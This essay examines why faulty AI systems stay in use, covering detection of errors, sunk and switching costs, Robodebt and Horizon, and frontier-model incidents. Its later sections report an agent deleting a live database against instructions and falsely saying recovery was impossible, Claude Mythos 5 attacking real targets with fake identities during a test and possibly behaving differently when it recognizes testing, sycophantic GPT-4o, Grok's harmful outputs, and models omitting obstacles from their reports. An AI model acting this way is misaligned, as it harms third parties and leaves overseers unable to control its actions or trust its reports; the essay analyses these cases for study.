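A buyer can tell when a program crashes, but a program with a security hole runs normally until somebody exploits it. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which 45 percent of AI-generated code samples failed security checks, and other research in which developers thought AI-generated code was safer than human-written code, although the evidence suggested the opposite. Similarly, a faulty research analysis still produces a chart and a conclusion, and a client who couldn't do the analysis herself would have to hire someone else to repeat it to find the error.

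Whether something is a credence good depends on the buyer. A lawyer can read the cases a brief cites, while her client mostly has to trust her. Time matters as much as expertise, since a skilled programmer who accepts 2,000 lines of generated code without reading them is in much the same position as a novice.

Customer satisfaction is a poor substitute for checking, because it reflects only the qualities customers can judge. Blanchard and colleagues describe a car-choice experiment in which participants found AI-based search more satisfying than conventional search even when it led them to less accurate decisions. The programmers METR studied similarly misjudged how much time AI had saved them.

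Economists have mostly studied credence goods because they make cheating easy. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, modeled a market in which suppliers compete for customers who can't assess the service they need before or after buying it. They proved that such a market has no fraud-free equilibrium. The model fits AI imperfectly, since a mechanic knows whether the old part worked, whereas an AI developer may not know which of its system's answers are wrong. It is better for both developer and customer to be unaware of an error than for one to defraud the other, but then nobody in the transaction can report the failure.

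### Blaming the user, the data or chance

People may notice a bad outcome without connecting it to the AI system. Anthis and colleagues point out that with generative AI, it's often unclear whether the tool failed or the user asked badly. A user who gets a poor answer may simply rewrite the prompt. If the second answer is good, she'll probably blame her first prompt, even if the model would have answered it correctly on another try.

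Organizations stand to benefit from this explanation. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) describes a German case over false statements in Google's AI-generated search overviews. The court rejected the defense that users knew not to trust AI blindly, and found that nothing had warned readers that the content might be unreliable. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal likewise rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity, and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information.

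Courts have treated invented citations as lawyers' professional failure to check their work, not as excusable errors by a tool, according to Blanchard and colleagues. This is probably the right rule for keeping filings accurate, but it may help explain why most entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database don't identify the AI product.

Researchers can also classify a failure by what the human did wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) labeled 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database according to whether people had relied on AI without adequate checking or supervision. In incidents of overreliance, the system was usually wrong and a person didn't check it, and fixing either problem might have prevented the harm. An organization that notices only the missed check will retrain its staff and keep the system.

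Organizations can also explain away an error by blaming poor data. If a risk score turns out to be wrong and the file contained an outdated address, the office may correct the address without checking whether it affected the score.

Chance is the hardest explanation to rule out. If 10 percent of patients with some condition get worse under ordinary care, and flawed AI advice raises this to 11 percent, one bad outcome in 11 is due to the AI, but no doctor can tell which one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, a study would need about 15,000 patients treated with the system and 15,000 treated without it. In a hospital with 500 such patients a year, the system would cause about five extra bad outcomes annually, and doctors could easily attribute each of them to chance.

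### What happens as systems improve?

Developers can most easily fix the errors that users report, so obvious errors will probably decline faster than subtle ones. Reviewers who seldom find anything wrong may also look less carefully. Suppose a system's failure rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent and the detection rate falls from 50 percent to 10 percent. In 10,000 cases, noticed failures drop from 50 to 1, while unnoticed failures drop only from 50 to 9. Users judging by the failures they noticed would think the system had become fifty times better, when it had become ten times better. If better checking tools instead raised the detection rate to 90 percent, users would notice 9 of the 10 remaining failures.

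The evidence that reviewers relax is fairly good but indirect. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers, and people presumably trust a system more as its record improves. Errors may also become harder to recognize. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) argues that users miss a language model's mistakes partly because its wording is fluent and checking takes effort. That effort will tend to grow as models take on longer and harder tasks. None of these studies followed the same reviewers over several years while a system improved, which a proper test would require.

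Feedback can counteract the effect. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half the participants earned a bonus for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. The share of faulty advice they rejected rose from 20 to 42 percent, according to PsyPost. An employer can offer bonuses for accuracy, but it can give immediate feedback only if someone already knows the answer.

Tools that make checking easier look more practical. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) asked people to vet AI-generated answers, some of them wrong, using the full document, a search tool that retrieved the relevant passages, or a language model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer. With the search tool, participants worked faster than with the full document and reached about the same quality. They were also fast with the explanation, but they trusted it too much and became less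 accurate. Blanchard and colleagues found a similar pattern in their review. Source citations helped people avoid wrong answers, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. General warnings that AI makes mistakes did little, but telling people where a particular system tends to fail helped them find its errors.

A model's output can also include arguments against its own answer. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), some participants saw a language model's guess along with its arguments for both possible answers to a question. The guess multiplied the odds they gave that answer by about three, compared with about five for participants who saw no such arguments. They were also more accurate when the guess was wrong, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating.

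Automated checkers can find errors that people have missed. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model examined curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed. Only one held up when the maintainers checked them, but it was a real flaw. The paper also warns that AI-written tests often run and pass but catch fewer faults than tests written by people. A passing test can do harm if it leads a programmer to skip reading the code.

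Checkers also catch some kinds of error much more easily than others. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older open models on research manuscripts containing 145 verified errors. The better one, Pixtral-Large, caught around 70 percent of invalid statistical claims, at most 36 percent of contradictory numbers, and none of the cases where the text reversed a trend. Explicitly telling it to verify the manuscript raised its overall detection rate to 25 percent, from 14 or 18 percent depending on whether it also saw the figures. Current models are far more capable and would surely score higher. But a checker with a high average could still miss almost every error of one type, particularly if it shares a blind spot with the model that wrote the text.

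## Do past spending and dependence keep failing systems running?

An organization may notice failures, trace them to a system and still keep using it. People often say the organization had spent too much to stop. That can mean several things, some of which are good reasons to keep the system.

A sunk cost is money or effort already spent that can't be recovered. A switching cost is the money, effort and risk involved in leaving the system. Suppose a county has paid $5 million for a program that scores reports of child abuse. The $5 million is sunk, but retraining hotline workers to manage without the program would be a switching cost. The county might also keep the program for another six months just because the developer has promised a better version.

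### When leaving is worth it

Let *B* be the benefit the system will bring over the next few years and *F* the expected cost of its failures. Let *A* be the value of the best alternative, after allowing for the alternative's own failures, and *S* the switching cost. The organization should leave if

*A* − *S* > *B* − *F*

Past spending appears on neither side, because the money is gone in both cases. But what the money bought can still matter. For example, if the county's $5 million paid for clean records that make the program more useful, those records raise *B*.

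In an invented example, keeping the system brings 2 million in benefit and 3 million in failure costs, while abandoning it brings 1 million in benefit and costs 1.5 million.

| Situation | Staying | Leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers know all the costs | 2 − 3 = −1 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | Leaving is better |
| Managers notice a third of the failure costs | 2 − 1 = +1 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | Staying looks better, wrongly |
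| Switching costs 2.5 instead of 1.5 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 | Staying is better |

Low detection rates can therefore keep a bad system running even if nobody cares about past spending. In this example, managers would have to notice more than five-sixths of the failure costs before dropping the system looked better. In the last row, the system does more harm than good and the organization is still right to keep it, so continued use does not always show bad judgment.

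The possibility of a fix can also change whether an organization should leave now. Suppose waiting for one attempted repair costs another 0.3 million in failures, and a successful repair would make staying worth 1.5 million. If the repair fails, the organization can still leave at a loss of 0.5 million. Success would improve the outcome by 2 million, so waiting is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 15 percent.

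The chance that the next repair works should fall with every failed attempt. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the fault can be fixed at all, and each attempt on a fixable fault works half the time. The first attempt then has a 25 percent chance of success. If it fails, the second has about a 17 percent chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10 percent chance. The organization should wait for two attempts and leave if both fail. But while it waits for the second, an outsider can't easily tell whether it will leave after another failure or go on to wait for a tenth attempt.

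### Sunk costs in the laboratory

By the rule above, two organizations with the same prospects should make the same choice, however much each has already spent. Researchers can test whether people follow this rule by describing a troubled project to them, varying only the amount already spent, and asking whether they would continue. "Escalation of commitment" means continuing a failing course of action when one should stop or change it.

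*Understanding Runaway Information Technology Projects* (Keil, Mixon and colleagues, 1994) reported a series of such experiments on computing projects, in which high sunk costs seemed to make people more willing to continue. A follow-up, *A Cross-Cultural Study on Escalation of Commitment Behavior in Software Projects* (Keil, Tan and colleagues, 2000), used matching experiments in Finland, the Netherlands and Singapore to test whether this depended on national culture. Sunk cost increased people's willingness to continue, and so did a belief that continuing carried little risk.

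Wang and Keil (2007), in *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, combined the results of 20 experiments. They found a large sunk cost effect, which was stronger for information technology projects. This may be because software is harder to inspect than something like a bridge, so a manager can believe for longer that an unfinished program is nearly ready.

Most of these participants were making hypothetical decisions about other people's money. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) gave participants real incentives and had them decide whether to add to an initial investment. The larger that investment had been, the less likely they were to continue. With hypothetical scenarios, the researchers reproduced the usual sunk-cost effect. People may therefore be worse at predicting how they would treat a loss than at dealing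 with one, at least when they are investing for themselves and have nobody to impress.

### How often software projects escalate

Managers of real projects do have people to impress. For *Why Software Projects Escalate* (2000), Keil, Mann and Rai surveyed American information systems auditors, on the grounds that auditors know about troubled projects and have less reason than managers to defend them. Of 2,231 auditors, 579 replied. The survey counted a project as escalated if it was in trouble and kept receiving resources although the auditor thought the organization should have stopped or redirected it.

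Experienced auditors' answers implied that between 30 and 40 percent of projects escalated to some degree. Escalation lasted 21 months on average. Auditors judged only 23 percent of the escalated projects to be completed and successful, compared with 84 percent of the projects that did not escalate. This comparison exaggerates the damage, because the survey asked auditors to pick completed projects that had gone smoothly for the second group.

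Past spending predicted escalation less strongly than the argument that a project was nearly finished or had come too far to quit. The odds that a project had escalated were about four times as high if the person in charge had cited past investment as a reason to continue, and about 21 times as high if that person had argued that the project was too far along to stop or almost done. They were about seven times as high if bad news had been hidden or softened. Each figure adjusts for project size, but they come from separate statistical models, so they can't be multiplied together.

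The 21-fold figure is imprecise, with a plausible range from 8 to 54, and the auditors were recalling other people's motives. The two arguments are also hard to separate, because a project that has used most of its budget will usually sound close to completion. An auditor who heard a manager say "we've put too much into this" may have reported both arguments.

The survey is about building systems. The desire to finish may be weaker once a system is running, because a deployed system has no point of completion, although a promised repair can have much the same effect. An agency that expects the next version to solve the problem can feel for years that it is nearly finished.

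### Organizations with a system already in use

Past spending appears to matter less for systems already in use. *The end of the information system life* (2010) proposed that investing in a system makes an organization less inclined to give it up. A survey published the next year tested this idea with senior decision makers at American and Canadian organizations. Managers interviewed beforehand had said things that supported the theory, but in the survey, investment did not significantly weaken intentions to replace a system. Shortcomings in the system's capabilities, poor availability of support, and weak technical links to other systems strengthened those intentions.

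Furneaux and Wade (2017) later found a less direct role for investment. For *Impediments to Information Systems Replacement*, they surveyed 112 senior information systems managers. Managers saw more risk in replacing a system when the organization had invested heavily in it or when it was complex, and those who saw more risk were less inclined to replace it.

This could be a sunk-cost effect, if managers who have spent a lot exaggerate the danger of leaving to justify staying. It could also be a correct judgment. An organization that has spent ten years adapting a payroll system has probably tied other systems to it, trained people on it and moved old records into it, so leaving is riskier. The money is sunk in either case, but the amount spent helps predict future switching costs. Johnson and colleagues found that owners were slower to abandon algorithms on which other processes depended,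 which also fits the second explanation.

*Determinants of packaged software discontinuance intentions* (2014), a master's thesis based on a South African survey, also found that poor performance was among the strongest predictors of managers' intentions to drop a software package, along with poor fit and weak integration with the rest of the business.

Laboratory and field results might differ for several reasons. An experiment can vary past spending while holding future prospects constant, which isolates the effect of sunk cost. In real organizations, systems that have had more spent on them tend to be both more useful and harder to abandon, and a survey can only partly separate these effects from that of sunk cost. The experiments also mostly concern unfinished projects, whose value is not yet known, while managers who run a system every day have some experience of how well it works. Finally,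 the price of something already bought tends to have less effect on decisions about using it as time passes.

The managers in all these surveys were also reporting intentions. A manager may intend to replace a system and then fail to get the budget, or may have no plan to replace it until a newspaper asks about it. She is unlikely to tell a researcher that she is keeping a bad system because she chose it.

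### Companies that overpaid

Company acquisitions provide better evidence from actual behavior. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) uses deals in which the buyer had agreed to pay with a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rose between the binding agreement and completion, the buyer paid more for the same business. This is close to an experiment because the extra cost came from general market movements and was unrelated to the business's quality.

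Buyers that happened to pay more for a business were less likely to sell it later. Moving from the cheaper quarter of these chance differences in price to the more expensive quarter cut the rate of later sales by 8 to 9 percent. If 30 in 100 businesses would otherwise have been sold, that reduction would bring the number to between 27 and 28. The data covered deals between 1980 and 2016 and included 558 observations after filtering, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms’ investment decisions*.

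The effect occurred mainly while the chief executive who made the purchase was still in office. A successor faces the same switching costs but has no earlier decision to defend, so this suggests personal commitment more than real difficulty in leaving. If the same is true of AI systems, a change of leadership should make withdrawals more likely even when the system's behavior hasn't changed. However, the effect was fairly small, and selling a subsidiary is very different from turning off a program.

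### Five years of warnings about Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, mentioned earlier, shows how much an organization can know about a system's problems and still keep running it. The scheme did arithmetic on welfare records and used no machine learning, but the problem of stopping it would have been the same if it had. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), documented it in unusual detail. Most of the account below comes from the inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

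The Department of Human Services compared the income that welfare recipients had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the recipient didn't explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights it covered, but the law based benefits on what a person had actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and then correctly declared no income while claiming benefits. Her earnings averaged A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the system would treat her as having earned that amount all year and charge her for the benefits she had received.

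Staff had previously used such mismatches to choose about 20,000 files a year to check by hand. Under the new scheme, the department planned to review 866,857 cases from three financial years with as little staff involvement as possible. After pilots in 2015, it launched the online system fully in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week.

Officials had heard that averaging was unlawful before the scheme began. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, dates the first such advice to November 2014.

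| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | The Department of Social Services received advice that averaging did not accord with the law | The proposal of March 2015 didn't mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | The press and welfare groups described demonstrably wrong debts | Ministers defended the scheme and went on the attack against people who complained |
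| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined whether the scheme was legal | Officials gave him a new opinion in favor of averaging and explained away the 2014 advice with an untrue account |
| By mid-2018 | Members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt | The department corrected the individual cases and kept averaging |
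| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice stated that averaging was not permissible | Officials never had the draft finalized or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers gave similar advice about a case in the Federal Court | The department chose to recalculate the debt to zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, agreed that averaging alone was not enough | The government settled a second case and stopped raising debts solely by averaging |

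The minister announced the change on November 19, 2019, five years after the first advice. Two welfare recipients forced the change by taking the government to court, after years of publicity, complaints and tribunal rulings had failed.

The Ombudsman's inquiry may have prolonged the scheme. Its April 2017 report criticized technical problems but accepted that the system calculated debts accurately from the available information, and ministers then cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful. The tribunal rulings had little effect partly because the tribunal didn't publish them. Pro Bono Australia cites a Guardian report of 76 further cases in which the tribunal set debts aside and the government chose not to appeal. An appeal would have led to published rulings.

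The cost of ending the scheme seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the money already spent on it. The government had budgeted for savings of A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare measures, mostly from this scheme, and ending it meant giving up those savings. It also meant admitting that the debts were unlawful, which would invite claims for refunds, and each new debt added to the amount the government might have to repay. The inquiry concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme in early 2017, but chose instead to "double down".

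People who received false debts bore most of the harm, and the department counted the money it collected from them as a benefit. In early 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 percent of those who had been through the online system. The scheme was also going badly for the department, which had to bring in many temporary staff to handle inquiries, and it became clear that the promised savings would never be made.

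The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totaling A$1.751 billion. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, class action members also received about A$112 million in compensation in 2022, and the Federal Court approved a new settlement worth another A$475 million on June 23, 2026.

Some of the delay was deliberate concealment, which no decision rule covers. The royal commission found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The royal commission recommended a body with power to audit automated decisions, and publishing the rules and algorithms so that outside experts could check them.

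### Horizon, the system that stayed

The British Post Office's Horizon software caused similar harm, but it stayed in use after the scandal. The Post Office introduced Horizon in 1999 to keep its branches' accounts. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office generally held the branch manager responsible. Prosecutors, most often the Post Office itself, brought cases against more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015.

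Branch managers complained from early on, and the trade magazine Computer Weekly published some of their stories in 2009. The Post Office kept insisting that the Horizon software was robust. In December 2019, the High Court in London ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls.

The ruling rejected the Post Office's defense of Horizon, but the software stayed in use. Thousands of branches relied on it to serve customers every day, and the Post Office's attempt to build a replacement ran years late. Branches were still using a later version in 2025. Australia could announce an end to averaging, which had produced false debt notices, because the public didn't depend on it, but a post office can't open without a way to record its sales.

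### What ties users to language models

Switching to another language model supplier can be fairly easy for a company, because many programs only send text to a model and receive text back. A programmer may be able to redirect those requests in an afternoon, though checking that the new model does the job will take longer. Switching is much harder when the company has built agents around how one model behaves, connected them to internal records, and put the supplier through a security review.

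Few customers seem to switch suppliers, even where switching is easy. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed technical leaders in 2025 about the models they used. Over the previous year, only 11 percent had switched suppliers, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier and 23 percent had made no change. The survey doesn't show that the other 89 percent were stuck. If rival models are about equally good and make similar mistakes, customers gain little by switching, and a small expense or inconvenience is enough to deter them.

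Going back to working without AI can be hard, because people may have lost the skills they would need. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) studied an accounting firm whose employees had relied on automated software functions for years. As they came to depend on the software, they grew complacent and paid less attention to the work, which weakened their understanding and made them more dependent. They were still responsible for accounts they no longer fully understood, and managers had grown complacent too, so nobody was in a good position to notice the problem.

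Accounting software automates a narrow task, but a language model may help with nearly everything an office worker does, so the same process could affect more skills. We can't tell from one firm how fast this happens, though, and some skills, such as long division for accountants who use spreadsheets, may not be worth preserving. Losing a skill matters if employees still need it to judge the output or to take over when the system fails.

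People may also become unwilling to work without AI before they lose the ability to. In METR's second experiment, many programmers withheld tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. An employer that withdrew the tool would face that reluctance, and perhaps resignations, even if everyone could still write code.

These costs can grow while an organization decides. In the earlier example, with all the failure costs known, leaving was better as long as switching cost less than 2 million. Suppose switching costs 1.5 million today, and the cost rises by 0.3 million for each year that employees go without practice. After two years it would cost 2.1 million, so a manager reviewing the case then would be right to keep the system, even though it has not improved and should have been dropped earlier.

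## Do customers leave when a frontier model misbehaves?

Most customers will probably stay with a faulty system, because they miss its errors or face switching costs. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, provide a test of this because several have misbehaved in well-documented ways since early 2025. Each case can be examined for who noticed the misbehavior and how, what the developer did, and whether customers left.

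### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports of ChatGPT praising almost any idea and supporting delusions and destructive plans.

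Users' approval had helped cause the sycophancy. OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

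OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a few users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, those users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy. It chose to trust the favorable user data over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

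The update could do well in a test and still draw complaints days later because an average rating can hide a small group of unhappy users. Suppose one user in a thousand found the answers alarming. A test on 10,000 people would include about ten of them, too few to noticeably change the average. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a full release would reach 500,000 such people, any of whom could post a screenshot. Some answers may also have alarmed only people who saw them online, while pleasing the users who received them.

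By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began rolling back to the previous version, which took about a day.

Customers had only a few days to leave over the update, and OpenAI's long account of the episode doesn't mention anyone leaving. That October, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. Any losses were therefore smaller than the gains.

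The episode is one of the better examples of users catching something close to misalignment. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The model's behavior was a consistent tendency produced by training, not an occasional slip, even if one could object that a model trained on approval has no goal beyond producing the kind of answer that scored well.

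### Why people return to a flattering model

People made fun of the April update because its flattery was so extreme, but milder flattery may attract customers. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common flattery was in 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

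The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up the chatbot either to be critical or to be sycophantic about as often as commercial models are.

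After the live chats, participants who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt 25 percent more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one, and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13 percent more inclined to return to it for similar questions, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Many described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

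These participants reported their intentions after only one conversation, and someone who keeps getting bad advice may eventually stop asking for it. The experiments also had no neutral version of the chatbot, so the 13 percent compares a chatbot that takes the user's side with one that criticizes the user. A tactful, balanced model might keep more of its users than the critical version did. Still, taking the user's side made people want to come back, which counts against the expectation that customers will punish misbehavior. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will correct this fault.

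### Protests over GPT-4o's removal

Many ChatGPT users protested in 2025 over the loss of a model, not over misbehavior. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. In its later retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) said some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

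The subscribers who were angry in August 2025 may have missed a model that agreed with them more. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update months earlier, but The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes even the remaining model's style as people-pleasing. Anyone who treated the subscribers' anger as a sign of misbehavior would have concluded that GPT-5 was the problem.

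OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were distressed enough to build their own versions. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs send requests to its models, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

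OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This probably understates the model's following, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose it. That is still a small minority, and OpenAI said it had used feedback from these users to improve the personality of later models. The retirement therefore reflects most users' switch to other models, and is weak evidence about whether GPT-4o had behaved badly.

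### Grok's posts and images

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, published antisemitic posts, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Users spotted the posts at once because Grok replies to people in public. xAI deleted posts, then apologized four days later. It blamed a code update, separate from the underlying language model, that had made Grok prone to echoing users' extremist posts for 16 hours.

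One large customer backed away, but only temporarily. Wired reported in August 2025 that the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for US federal agencies, had dropped a planned agreement with xAI after the posts. In September, the same agency announced a deal that offered Grok to the federal government for 42 cents per agency. The Defense Department had announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million on July 14, six days after the posts, alongside similar contracts with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

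The second failure began around the end of December 2025, when X users started asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then announced measures to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing.

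Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in the second week of January 2026, and the Philippines soon followed. All three had restored access by early February, after X promised better safeguards. While the first blocks were in force, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would operate inside the Pentagon's networks.

Many of the users who requested these images got what they wanted, so they had no reason to leave. Many of the people in the photographs had never dealt with xAI, so they had no subscription to cancel. Governments acted for them, but a national block reflects a regulator's judgment and doesn't show what customers thought. It's also debatable how much of this was misbehavior by the model, since xAI had marketed Grok as more permissive than its rivals and objected to some of the results only after the public did.

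### The deleted database

An AI system that destroys a customer's data gives that customer a reason to leave. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent more than a week building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He wrote on X that the agent deleted his live database after he told it to make no more changes. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

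The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data. He tried anyway and got it back. Anyone would have noticed an empty database, but he learned that the statement about recovery was false only because he didn't believe it. He also reported that the agent had earlier filled a database with invented people.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied on X that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He promised a refund and described fixes, including automatic separation of test databases from live ones and a mode for planning changes without making them.

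Lemkin was furious in public, but he didn't leave Replit for good. SaaStr later described more applications it had built with Replit. Replit's other customers don't seem to have left either. Replit said in September 2025 that its annualized revenue had reached $150 million, up from $2.8 million less than a year earlier.

Lemkin may have been right that the repaired product was still worth using. His decision doesn't show how other customers reacted, and some may have canceled without posting about it. Replit also builds its agent on other companies' language models, so a customer who left Replit could easily have ended up using the same model through another product, without the model's developer losing any business.

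### Claude Mythos 5 and the real software project

Researchers often discover misbehavior in models or settings that customers never see. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, found a serious example in July 2026 while giving AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. Seven models made 122 attempts in total. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the limits of the test in 10 of them and acted against real people and organizations on the internet.

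Nine of the ten attempts involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts in all, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the agents caused any real harm.

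AISI's security staff noticed the behavior on July 28, when a general monitoring system flagged unusual data leaving the test machines. They stopped every run within an hour, but it had started on July 25. Outsiders had also noticed part of it. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious examined it in a secure environment. To them, though, the fake accounts could have belonged to any human attacker, and connecting the attack to Claude required AISI's records.

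The test differed from ordinary use in several ways. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. In some attempts, faulty instructions also made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI says the faulty instructions don't fully explain the behavior, because some agents broke the limits even with correct ones.

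Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models.

Anthropic first responded by calling for a wider discussion of how to evaluate such agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes to its practices and attributed this incident and some earlier ones partly to two faults in its models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Newer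 Claude models attacked less in follow-up tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognized a test.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts from its own records. The search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which staff discovered only in August while collecting transcripts for an outside reviewer. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing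 else as serious.

Two of the companies affected by these incidents learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic told them, according to a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). If an organization can miss an intrusion into its own systems, a customer who only uses the same model for office work has almost no chance of learning about it independently.

AISI's findings probably didn't cause many customers to leave. AISI had tested a configuration that wasn't on sale, and saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. Customers who read the report had to decide whether the findings applied to the product they were paying for.

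### OpenAI's tests and pauses

OpenAI found a much subtler fault in two models that it released anyway. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, its November 2026 announcement, reports that the models took fewer improper actions than their predecessor in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that it says substantially reduce these omissions.

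A user would find such an omission hard to notice. Suppose an accountant asks for a summary of 12 monthly reports, and the model finds only 11. If the model doesn't report the gap, she won't know to look for the missing report. Her summary will look complete but be wrong about the year, and she may be more satisfied than if the model had reported the problem. OpenAI's testers could catch such omissions because they already knew which obstacles the model would meet.

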